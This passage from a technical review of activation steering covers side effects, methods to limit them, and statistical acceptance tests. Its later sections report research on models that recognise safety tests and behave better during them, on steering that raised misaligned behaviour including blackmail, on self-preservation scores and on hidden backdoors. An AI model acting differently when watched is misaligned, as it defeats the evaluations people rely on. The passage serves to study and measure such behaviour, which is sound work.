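| Less sycophancy | SOLAR-10.7B | 79% | 71% | 60% |

Choosing the right heads mattered a lot for verse and much less for sycophancy, where steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time. The sycophancy prompts asked for a critique of a haiku that the user claimed to love or hate, and steering counted as successful if the model gave more criticism. But a sycophantic model also criticises a haiku more when the user hates it, so the vector may have made the model act as if the user disliked the poem, rather than changing how sycophantic it was. On a different test,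 in which experts state an opinion and the model can agree or disagree, the success rate fell to between 10% and 30%. Verse steering succeeded on 20% to 80% of new creative-writing prompts, depending on the model.

Steering only a few attention heads did not reduce the loss of general knowledge. Steering the smallest sets of heads chosen by the ranking methods tended to cause the largest drops on MMLU, while steering every head at the lowest strength often worked well and lowered accuracy only a little. This is probably because a small set needs stronger steering. The best settings for difference-of-means vectors on small sets multiplied the vector by 6 to 10. However, steering every head sometimes made answers less fluent or less relevant.

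Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, narrow the edit further by adding no new vector at all. At each layer and token position they multiply the existing activation by 1 + βα. Training sets α separately for each location, and the user sets β, which controls the strength and sign of the whole edit. Their prompts have a right and a wrong one-word answer, such as "Berlin" and "Paris" after a text that misstates the capital of Germany. Training maximises

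Ψ = E + λ_F F + λ_M M,

where the two λs set the weight of the second and third terms:

- E, effectiveness, is highest when the right answer beats the wrong one at β = 1 and loses to it at β = −1.
- F, faithfulness, is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the edit.
- M, minimality, is minus the sum of the absolute values of α, which drives most of them to zero.

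In GPT-2 Small, scaling did about as well as steering vectors trained on the same objective at balancing effectiveness and faithfulness, and it usually changed fewer locations. It also has far fewer parameters to fit, with 912 for a 19-token prompt in the 48 layers of GPT-2-XL, compared with 1,459,200 for a separate vector at each location. The steering vectors were generally more effective on the training prompts but lost much of that advantage on new ones, probably because they had overfitted.

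The faithfulness term is meant to protect all the other words, but it also penalises the intended change. Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.6, "Paris" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. An edit that swaps the first two probabilities and changes no others still has a divergence of 0.21 instead of zero. Scaling also can't separate features that share a location, because multiplying an activation by 1.5 makes every feature in it 50% stronger.

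### Projecting out a protected direction

When a steering vector overlaps with a feature the user wants to protect, the user can subtract the overlap. Suppose the vector for friendliness is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the model's direction for refusal is p = (1, 0, 0). Their overlap, v·p, is 0.6, so steering with α = 5 raises the friendliness reading by 5 and the refusal reading by 3. Projecting out the refusal direction gives

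v′ = v − (v·p)p = (0, 0.8, 0).

With the same α, the edit is now (0, 4, 0). It no longer changes the refusal reading, but it raises friendliness by only 3.2, which is 36% less than without the projection. In general, when two directions have a cosine similarity of c, projecting one out of the other removes a share c² of the target effect. At a similarity of 0.87, that would be 76%.

The user can recover the full effect by steering with (0, 6.25, 0), which is 25% longer than the original vector. But a longer vector disturbs other features more. A third feature along (0, 0.6, 0.8) would have risen by 2.4 with the original vector and now rises by 3.75.

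The projection also protects refusal only at the layer where the user adds the vector. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes

max(0, h₂ − 3),

where h₂ is the activation's second coordinate, and lowers the refusal reading by 0.4 times the result. For a text with the activation (2, 1, 0), the unit is off and the refusal reading is 2. The longer push changes the activation to (2, 7.25, 0), where the refusal reading is still 2. The later unit then computes 4.25 and lowers refusal by 1.7, to 0.3.

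If the later layer were linear, the user could find the direction that feeds the later refusal reading and project that out too. A threshold makes this impossible because the effect depends on the text. If the activation starts at (2, −4, 0), for example, the same push takes the second coordinate to 2.25, the unit stays off, and refusal stays at 2. A tester who used only such texts would find no interference.

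The lost refusal is a mediated effect of friendliness if ordinary friendly text also activates this unit, and an artifact of the steering if ordinary text never does.

### What happens when vectors are perpendicular

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether removing the overlap between steering vectors allows personality traits to be steered independently. They built vectors for the Big Five traits in two 8-billion-parameter models. The vectors overlapped substantially, so they tried several ways of reducing the overlap. The strictest method made all five vectors exactly perpendicular and treated them symmetrically, so the order of the traits did not matter.

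A judge model then scored each of the five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in scores between steering up and steering down in Llama-3-8B.

| Steered trait | Change in that trait, original vectors | Largest change in another trait, original vectors | Change in that trait, perpendicular vectors | Largest change in another trait, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
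| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effect by only about 7% on average in Llama and about 15% in Ministral. For most traits, that side effect remained nearly as large as the intended change. So overlap between the vectors at the steered layer can explain only a small part of these side effects. Some of the rest may result from the change in the target trait, since a character who sounds open and outgoing may also sound less anxious. The judge may also treat the traits as related.

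The answers also became less fluent. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the shared part of the vectors helps the model write fluently. However, their fluency baseline comes from an earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), and the mildest reduction in overlap lowered fluency about as much as the strictest, so the loss may have another cause. The earlier paper found that strict orthogonality substantially weakened the steering itself.

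Some steering vectors interfere with each other even though they barely overlap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering one trait still changed others. According to the paper, this happens because different vectors cause the same general change in how independently the model acts.

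Interference between traits can be weaker than this. In *PERSONA* (2026), where the vectors were also nearly perpendicular, steering towards nervousness changed carelessness 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

Choosing another layer does not solve the problem either. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and point in strongly opposed directions at another. A user who picks the layer with the least overlap therefore cannot assume that the overlap will stay low in later layers.

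### Steering several traits at once

Removing overlap is more useful when someone wants to control two related traits together. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI therapist that should be warm but not sycophantic. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat against sycophancy also made it much less warm.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
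|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by adding the two vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by adding in separate coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting the separate coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Ogasawara and colleagues describe each activation by one coordinate for each steering vector plus a remainder that steering leaves alone. If u₁ and u₂ are the vectors, the activation is

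x = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r,

where r is perpendicular to both. Changing z₁ leaves z₂ as it was, even if the vectors are nearly parallel, and the user can change the two in either order.

This does not make the directions narrower, because raising z₁ by 1 still adds exactly u₁ to the activation, as ordinary steering does, including whatever u₁ shares with u₂ or with features nobody listed. The improvement in warmth presumably comes from choosing better amounts of each vector. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87, each raises the other's reading by 87% as much as its own, so adding both at full strength overshoots. Even with the new method, warmth stayed almost 20 points below its unsteered level. The researchers think this is partly because warmth and sycophancy are intrinsically linked.

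### Choosing a vector by its measured effects

Many different vectors can produce the same target effect, so researchers can look for one with fewer side effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* added random perpendicular vectors to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. With ten random additions per trait, the target behaviour changed by an average of only 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations. A test that measures only the target behaviour would therefore barely detect what else a vector contains.

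Chalnev and colleagues use this freedom to choose vectors by their effect on the model's text. The direction a sparse autoencoder assigns to a feature often does not predict this effect well. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years, which usually come next. The largest effect was on a feature with no clear meaning that is active on 45% of tokens.

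Their method works as follows:

1. Steer the model with some vector x, let it write many short texts, and collect unsteered texts for comparison.
2. Run both sets of texts through the model and record the average strength of every autoencoder feature. The difference between the averages is the vector's effect, y.
3. Do this for 50,000 vectors and fit the linear formula ŷ = xM + b, which predicts the effect of any vector.
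4. To target feature j, compute

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖.

According to the fit, column Mⱼ of the matrix is the direction that most increases feature j. The constant b represents the changes that occur whichever vector the user adds, and Mb is a direction that tends to produce them. Subtracting Mb from Mⱼ leaves a vector that causes less of this shared change. The fit uses finished text, so it includes the effects of later layers.

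The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B towards nine topics and multiplied a score for the topic by a score for coherence. At each method's best strength, the product averaged 0.36 for the new vectors, 0.22 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.13 for the autoencoder's own directions. The new method did best on seven of the nine topics. For London it scored 0.54, while neither of the others exceeded 0.05. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, difference-of-means vectors sometimes did better.

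This score measures whether the text stays on topic and makes sense, so a London vector that also made the text angrier could still score well. At very high strengths, the actual London vector produced text entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. Also, the method can target only concepts that have a feature in the autoencoder.

*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) instead corrects an existing difference-of-means vector. It subtracts features whose descriptions seem unrelated to the target and adds others that seem relevant:

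v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful.

This method addresses confounds that the example prompts introduced into the vector, but it relies on accurate feature descriptions. If a feature described as "references to coffee" actually responds to the letters "coff", the method will keep or discard it for the wrong reason.

### Minimising the total disturbance

Protecting a few chosen directions leaves all the others exposed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to limit the disturbance to every feature at once. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and d the target direction, all scaled to length 1. If f is some other feature's direction, steering changes its reading by f·(x − h). The average of the squared change over all other features is

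J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ is the average of ffᵀ.

The method searches for the unit vector x that minimizes J while keeping its alignment with the target, d·x, at a value the user has chosen. The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. The penalty is high when many features lie close to a direction, because moving along it disturbs them all.

Suppose d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the user wants an alignment of 0.6. Suppose also that a squared change along the second axis is penalised nine times as heavily as one along the third. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The changes along the second and third axes are −0.12 and −0.16, so the penalty is 9 × 0.0144 + 0.0256, or about 0.155. The unit vector with the lowest penalty at that alignment is roughly (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), with a penalty of about 0.065. It moves further along the third axis to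 leave the second almost unchanged.

Nobody has a complete list of features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. This penalizes changes along a direction if activations usually extend far along it. The algorithm starts from the rotated activation and repeatedly takes small steps that reduce J without changing the length or the alignment.

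They steered four models to comply with harmful requests, then measured the models' accuracy on six short benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At equal rates of compliance, accuracy was up to 20 points higher with the new method than with vector addition. But plain rotation, which ignores Σ, did nearly as well. Averaged over steering strengths, the new method's compliance rate was between 0.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than rotation's, and its accuracy was within 0.3 points of rotation's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which rotation also does.

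The damage score J tracked performance. In one model, its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. This is weaker evidence for J than it appears, because the researchers varied the steering strength, and stronger steering would raise J and lower accuracy even if Σ were badly chosen.

Using ordinary text to set the penalties also has a drawback for safety, because a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 contributes almost nothing to the average of hhᵀ, even if it controls whether the model refuses a dangerous request. The framework lets users give such features extra weight, but they have to know which ones need it.

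### Staying within the normal range

Adding a vector of fixed length can push activations into states that no ordinary text produces, especially when they were already close to the target. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) replaces this constant push with Linear-AcT, a method that uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

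To reduce toxicity, for example, they record each coordinate of the activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences. They sort both lists of values, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fit a line

T(a) = ωa + β

that maps the toxic values onto their partners. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 0, 2 and 4 on toxic text and 5, 6 and 7 on non-toxic text. The line is T(a) = 0.5a + 5, which reproduces 5, 6 and 7. Adding the difference in means, which is 4, would give 4, 6 and 8, so two of the three values would fall outside the non-toxic range.

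The user chooses a strength λ between 0 and 1, and the edit replaces a with (1 − λ)a + λT(a). The researchers fit the layers in order, applying each layer's edit before measuring the next, so that later edits take account of earlier ones. When removing a behaviour, they edit only values within the range they saw in the examples.

| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
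| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.17% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Constant shift | 0.54% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.80% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Constant shift | 1.38% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 64.5% |

The constant shift in this comparison used the same layer-by-layer fitting and reduced toxicity just as well, so matching the spread of the activations brought no measurable benefit on that task. On a test of truthfulness, Linear-AcT did slightly better, by 0.9 points in Gemma and 0.3 in Llama. Its clearer advantage is that the same setting, λ = 1, worked across tasks, while the constant shift worked best at about 2.5 when the aim was to introduce a topic. A predictable setting makes users less likely to steer too hard by accident.

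Linear-AcT treats each coordinate separately, so it can produce combinations of values that never occur naturally. If two coordinates are always high or low together in non-toxic text, the edit may still make one high and the other low. This matters because features rarely line up with single coordinates.

Ogasawara and colleagues take a simpler approach that also makes the push depend on the text. They set the reading along the steering vector u to a target value t:

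x′ = x + (t − u·x)u.

When t comes from texts that show the trait, an activation whose reading already equals t does not change. This is a structural intervention on the reading at that layer. It changed the target about as much as adding a vector did. However, it still changes any feature that overlaps with u, and the size of that change now depends on the text.

### Steering only when needed

A steering vector for refusal can make a model turn down harmless requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore add the vector only when the prompt meets a condition. They build a second vector from examples of the condition, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and compare it with the model's activations as it reads the prompt. The edit is

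h′ = h + g(h)αv,

where g(h) is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

When g is 0, the model runs exactly as it would without steering, so those prompts have no side effects, but when g is 1, the vector has the same side effects as before. The benefit depends on how often the condition is wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, and the condition catches 90% of these but also 5% of the harmless ones. The system then steers 180 dangerous prompts and 490 harmless ones. That spares 95% of the harmless prompts, but nearly three quarters of the steered prompts did not need steering. The system also misses 20 dangerous prompts, which get no protection from steering.

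### Training against side effects

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, address these false alarms by training the model with the steering vector added. Using harmless prompts, they train the weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered model's predictions and those of the unsteered model. When they then steer the retrained model, the vector should have little effect on harmless prompts but keep its effect on attacks, which the training did not include.

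The best method in "Steering Without Side Effects" prevented 44% of the jailbreaks that worked on the original Llama-2-chat-7B, and the model remained almost as helpful on a standard test of conversation. The training compares the steered model's final predictions with the original model's, so it reduces side effects from any route, including later nonlinear layers. But it does so only on prompts similar to those in the training set. It also changes the model's weights, and avoiding that is one of steering's main attractions. A new vector would probably need new training.

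In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) steer the model during training so that the finished model needs no steering. Fine-tuning on flawed data can make a model more sycophantic, more malicious or more prone to invent facts. Subtracting the vector for one of these traits after training reduces the trait but can also lower general ability. The researchers instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the data. This limited the unwanted traits and preserved MMLU accuracy better than steering after training.

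The finished model runs without any edit to its activations, so steering doesn't push them outside their normal range during use. But training with the vector can still have side effects if the vector encodes more than the trait it is named for. For example, if the sycophancy vector also encodes warmth, training may compensate by making the weights less warm, which would leave the model colder once the vector is removed.

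## Deciding what a steering intervention can be relied on for

People steer models for three purposes, and a fault that ruins the result for one may hardly matter for another. A researcher who steers to find out what a model represents needs the effect to come from changing the named concept, because an effect that arises another way is evidence about something else. A tester who steers to see how a model behaves under altered conditions needs controls that distinguish the effects of the altered condition from those of general disturbance. A developer who steers a deployed model needs to know the side effects and keep them within set limits, even when the target concept causes them, because worse medical advice, for example, can harm patients whatever its cause.

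Suppose a vector reduces flattery partly by making the model colder. The vector would mislead a researcher looking for the model's concept of flattery, but a company might still use it in a program that checks tax forms, where a colder tone would matter little.

### Inferring what a model represents

This use needs a nearly ideal intervention, and a steering vector can fall short because of wording alone. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering's effects on a model's risky choices and on its reports about itself. When the researchers removed a component tied to particular words, vectors built from task instructions lost almost all of their effect on behaviour at every strength, but kept most of their effect on self-reports. Someone who saw only the original change in behaviour could have attributed it to the model's attitude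 to risk.

Steering with a second vector can also show that an effect isn't specific to the first vector's concept. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming, and the model became more aware of being evaluated. Features related to sycophancy raised that awareness by a similar amount, so the effect isn't specific to scheming and doesn't by itself show that scheming involves watching for tests.

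Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, so no single label fits that direction. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to behave this way, and difference-of-means vectors may rarely do so. Still, a steering result at one strength is weak evidence about what the same direction represents at another.

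### Testing a model that recognises tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness, and found that the effect on compliance with harmful requests differed between models in size and direction. Testers therefore can't assume that awareness improves behaviour by a fixed amount.

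Developers have tried using steering to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, then running the test again. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model they had trained to add type hints, which are optional notes about kinds of data, to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model act during evaluations as if it were deployed. The researchers could tell that it had worked because they knew how the deployed model behaved, which a tester doesn't know in a real safety test.

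Anthropic used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to a summary of *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, the unsteered model gave no misaligned responses in pre-deployment safety evaluations, but mentioned being evaluated more than 80% of the time. One steering vector left the rate of misaligned behaviour unchanged, while another raised it to 8%. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Anthropic steered with both autoencoder features and contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Both could make the model mention tests less often.

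The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 describes how researchers built four vectors from contrasting prompts about evaluation, testing or fiction, and subtracted each from the model's activations. They scaled each vector to about a tenth of the length of a typical middle-layer activation, roughly the most they could subtract before the model's output became strange.

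For comparison, they built several "random" vectors, each from a pair of sentences rather than a random direction. The sentences in each pair had similar structure and no connection to safety. For example, one was about a train arriving at a station and the other about a train leaving it.

| Test | Effect of suppressing evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Automated audits of behaviour | One vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour; the other three and the controls had much smaller effects |
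| Sabotage, framing someone for a crime, blackmail | Misalignment stayed near zero with every vector |
| Helping to deceive users; sycophancy | Scores stayed near zero with every vector |
| Practical biology questions | No significant change in accuracy |

The relevant vector came from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with one simply having a conversation. Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts increased the most. With this vector, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

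Steering also didn't fully suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic applied an activation oracle, a tool that interprets activations in words, to 50 tokens from each answer in the blackmail test. Steering had nearly eliminated open mentions of a test, but the oracle still found signs of awareness at fairly high rates. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore doesn't show what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test at all.

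### What the controls can rule out

The train vectors had much smaller effects on the audits than the testing vector. This counts against the idea that any steering vector of that size makes Opus 4.6 more willing to help with misuse, but it doesn't show that the testing vector worked by changing the model's belief about being tested. The testing vector might also weaken the mechanism the model uses to recognise harmful requests. The comparison with the train vectors wouldn't reveal this, because they might not overlap with that mechanism.

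Anthropic also raises the possibility that the model spots misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, suppressing that thought would make the model less safe than it is in deployment, where it would normally have the thought. The result would then exaggerate the danger even if steering affected the model's behavior only through the concept it targets.

Vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs may not be neutral. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the blackmail experiment on the open model GLM-5. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a vector made from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as one designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering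 towards "top shelf" produced no blackmail and frequent remarks about being evaluated.

The shelf vector changed how often the model mentioned being evaluated, so its effect on the blackmail rate may also have come through evaluation awareness. That effect therefore doesn't establish that awareness has little to do with the blackmail rate. The institute's researchers still think that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes of behaviour under evaluation. But the shelf vector shows that a tester can't treat one unrelated contrast as a baseline with no effect.

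*Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* (2026) used a different control, a truly random vector of the same length as its steering vector, and the model's behaviour stayed near its unsteered level. Such a vector overlaps very little with anything the model represents, so a steering vector can easily have a larger effect. Differences between real sentences are more likely to lie along directions the model uses, which makes them a stricter and more informative control. A tester would do well to include both.

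The number of controls matters as well. With 19 controls, a vector of the same kind would have a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of them. With only four controls, the chance would be 1 in 5. If the tester tries four such vectors and reports the strongest, the chance that it beats all 19 controls rises to 4 in 23, or about 17%. The tester would need 76 controls to bring that back to 5%. The tester should also run the controls at each steering strength, as the study of risk-taking did, because the range of effects they produce under weak steering is too narrow for judging strong steering.

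Controls like these can prevent a false conclusion. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off hidden backdoors in 16 models. A direction based on earlier backdoor-detection work did no better than random directions. Without that comparison, any success with the direction might have looked like evidence that the researchers had found the backdoor.

### Whether awareness explains the change

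To judge whether steering changes a behavior by changing evaluation awareness, a tester can compare how much the two changed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) steered a model against evaluation awareness on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. Refusals fell from 31.0% to 23.1%, while answers that mentioned a test fell from 14.0% to 11.0%. Even if every lost mention had been the only reason for a refusal, the drop in mentions would explain only 3 of the 7.9 percentage points by which refusals fell.

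The rest could come from awareness that the model didn't express, or from a direct effect of steering on refusal. A method that changes selected neurons instead of adding a vector provides some evidence for a direct effect. At similar refusal rates, it suppressed mentions of testing far more than steering did. If mentions track awareness equally well under both methods, steering must lower refusals partly through something other than reduced awareness.

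*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the opposite direction. Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards evaluation awareness lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, but the share of answers containing words that indicate awareness rose only from 0.8% to 5.2%. Suppressing awareness left the score nearly unchanged. This is only weak evidence that awareness had not been hiding bad behaviour, because the unsteered model mentioned tests in just 0.8% of its answers, so there was little visible awareness to remove.

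A tester can also change the target with a prompt, as in the earlier example of concision and expertise, and see whether the same side effects follow. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when a situation seems to be an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset, while steering vectors reduced it less. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

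The question has become more pressing with newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Steering could supply an estimate, but only a rough one if the controls were as limited as those for Opus 4.6.

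### Controlling a deployed model

Someone who only wants a better-behaved product may reasonably object that steering doesn't need to change only the concept it targets. Doctors prescribe many drugs that act on more than their target because the benefit outweighs the harm. Similarly, a steering vector that halves the number of dangerous answers but makes the model slightly wordier could be worth using, even if nobody knows how it works.

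But doctors can make that judgement because trials have recorded how often each of the drug's side effects occurs and at what dose, and the results carry over reasonably well from one group of patients to another. Most steering vectors have no such record. The matrix of 67 behaviours is the nearest thing to one, but it covers three small models. Other work has found that the same steering can move political answers left in one model and right in another, so a developer who replaces a model may need to measure the side effects again.

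Steering also has to be applied at the right strength. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares it to a drug with a range of useful doses. Below that range the model recovers from the push, and above it the model loses capability. If the range narrows in future models, there may eventually be no useful dose. Hewitt's vector with four functions also suggests caution about assuming that a slightly larger dose does slightly more of the same thing, and about combining vectors tested only separately.

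Users can also report rare side effects of steering if they know it is being used, as patients do with drugs they know they are taking. In June 2026 Anthropic announced in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that, in a narrow set of cases, it would modify users' queries and steer the model without telling them, to avoid helping with frontier model development. After strong criticism it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* (2026), and users now see when the system hands their request to a weaker model. Secret steering would have deprived Anthropic of such reports, because users who noticed a strange answer would have had no reason to suspect steering.

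### Variation from prompt to prompt

Average effects can hide failures on individual prompts. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets. On several of them, steering moved nearly half of the inputs away from the intended behaviour. Some behaviours could hardly be steered, and vectors often worked less well when the prompts changed.

The average effect can still be positive in such cases. Suppose steering raises a safety score by 0.4 points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30%. The average gain is 0.22 points, even though steering makes the answers to 30% of prompts less safe.

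Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for signs of unreliable steering in the examples used to build the vector. It tests Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. For example, two pairs with differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to the steering vector (1, 0), and so do two pairs with differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each difference has a cosine similarity to the vector of 0.995 in the first case but only 0.45 in the second, where the vector describes neither pair well.

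Braun found that well-separated examples also predict reliable steering, which conflicts with *What Can We Actually Steer?*. The disagreement may come partly from how each study measured separation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* used only the distance between the positive and negative examples, while Braun's index also accounts for the spread within each group. For example, two groups 2 units apart, each with a spread of 0.5, are 4 spreads apart and barely overlap, whereas groups 10 units apart with a spread of 10 are only 1 spread apart and overlap heavily.

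A developer can use these measurements to discard unpromising vectors cheaply, but still has to test the remaining ones on individual prompts.

### Whether a prompt would do better

A developer also has to ask whether steering is the best way to get the desired effect. On AxBench, the benchmark described earlier, prompts scored far higher than steering vectors or autoencoder features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (*AXBENCH*, 2025) built it from lists of 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept, and used it on two Gemma-2 models. They chose each method's steering strength on half of the test instructions and scored the method on the other half, because using the same instructions for both would favor settings that happened to suit those instructions.

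Prompting performed best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that act on activations, only one came close, and the researchers had introduced it themselves. It trains a single direction to both detect and produce a concept. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting concepts but scored low on steering, so success at detection is a poor reason to choose a vector for control.

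The comparison dates from January 2025 and used small models, but most later results are consistent with it, including those from the evaluation-marker study and the comparison of 23 methods described earlier. The main exception is the results on personality traits.

Steering may still be worth its side effects where prompts fail. Wu and colleagues note that jailbreaks can bypass a prompt and that fine-tuning depends on good data. A user can tell a model to ignore its instructions but can't remove a steering vector that way, although the user's text still influences how the model responds to the vector. A fair comparison would therefore set a vector and the best available prompt to produce the same target effect, then test both with hostile and ordinary users.

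### An acceptance test

Suppose a developer will accept a steering vector only if it changes the average refusal score by less than 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The developer tests it on 96 prompts, as Ong and colleagues did for each vector in their matrix. The smallest effect their design could detect was between 0.10 and 0.12 points, so a similar test could miss a change that exceeds the developer's limit.

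Suppose the upper figure, 0.12, is the change that a test at the usual 5% level would detect 80% of the time. Such a change is about 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.043. If refusal then falls by 0.07 points, the fall is only 1.6 standard errors and is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.15 to a rise of about 0.01, so the data are compatible both with no change and with a fall three times as large as the developer is willing to accept.

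An ordinary significance test assumes that steering has no effect and rejects that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. A study with very few prompts can hardly ever reject it, so the least thorough studies would tend to find the fewest side effects. Ong and colleagues set the nonsignificant entries in their matrix to zero, which is reasonable for mapping the main patterns but would be a mistake when certifying that an intervention is safe. Similarly, "no significant effect" on the biology questions in the Opus 4.6 system card does not by itself show that any change was negligible.

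An equivalence test assumes, unless the data show otherwise, that the change is at least as large as the margin, here 0.05 in either direction. The developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and accepts the vector only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. A vector whose true effect is at or beyond the margin then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

With 96 prompts, the interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the measured change. That is too wide to fit inside the margin even if the measured change is exactly zero, so this design can't certify any vector. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts, or 384.

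| Prompts | Smallest change the design detects | Interval extends on each side by | Largest measured change that passes | Chance that a vector with no effect passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.12 | 0.070 | None | 0% |
| 384 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 51% |
| 600 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 80% |
| 1,100 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 98% |

With 384 prompts, the developer can certify a vector, but about half of all perfectly harmless vectors would fail. If only a fall in refusal matters, the developer can use a one-sided test, which gives a harmless vector an 80% chance of passing with about 440 prompts. Adding prompts helps more than sampling more answers to the same 96 prompts, because part of the noise comes from real differences in how the model responds to different prompts.

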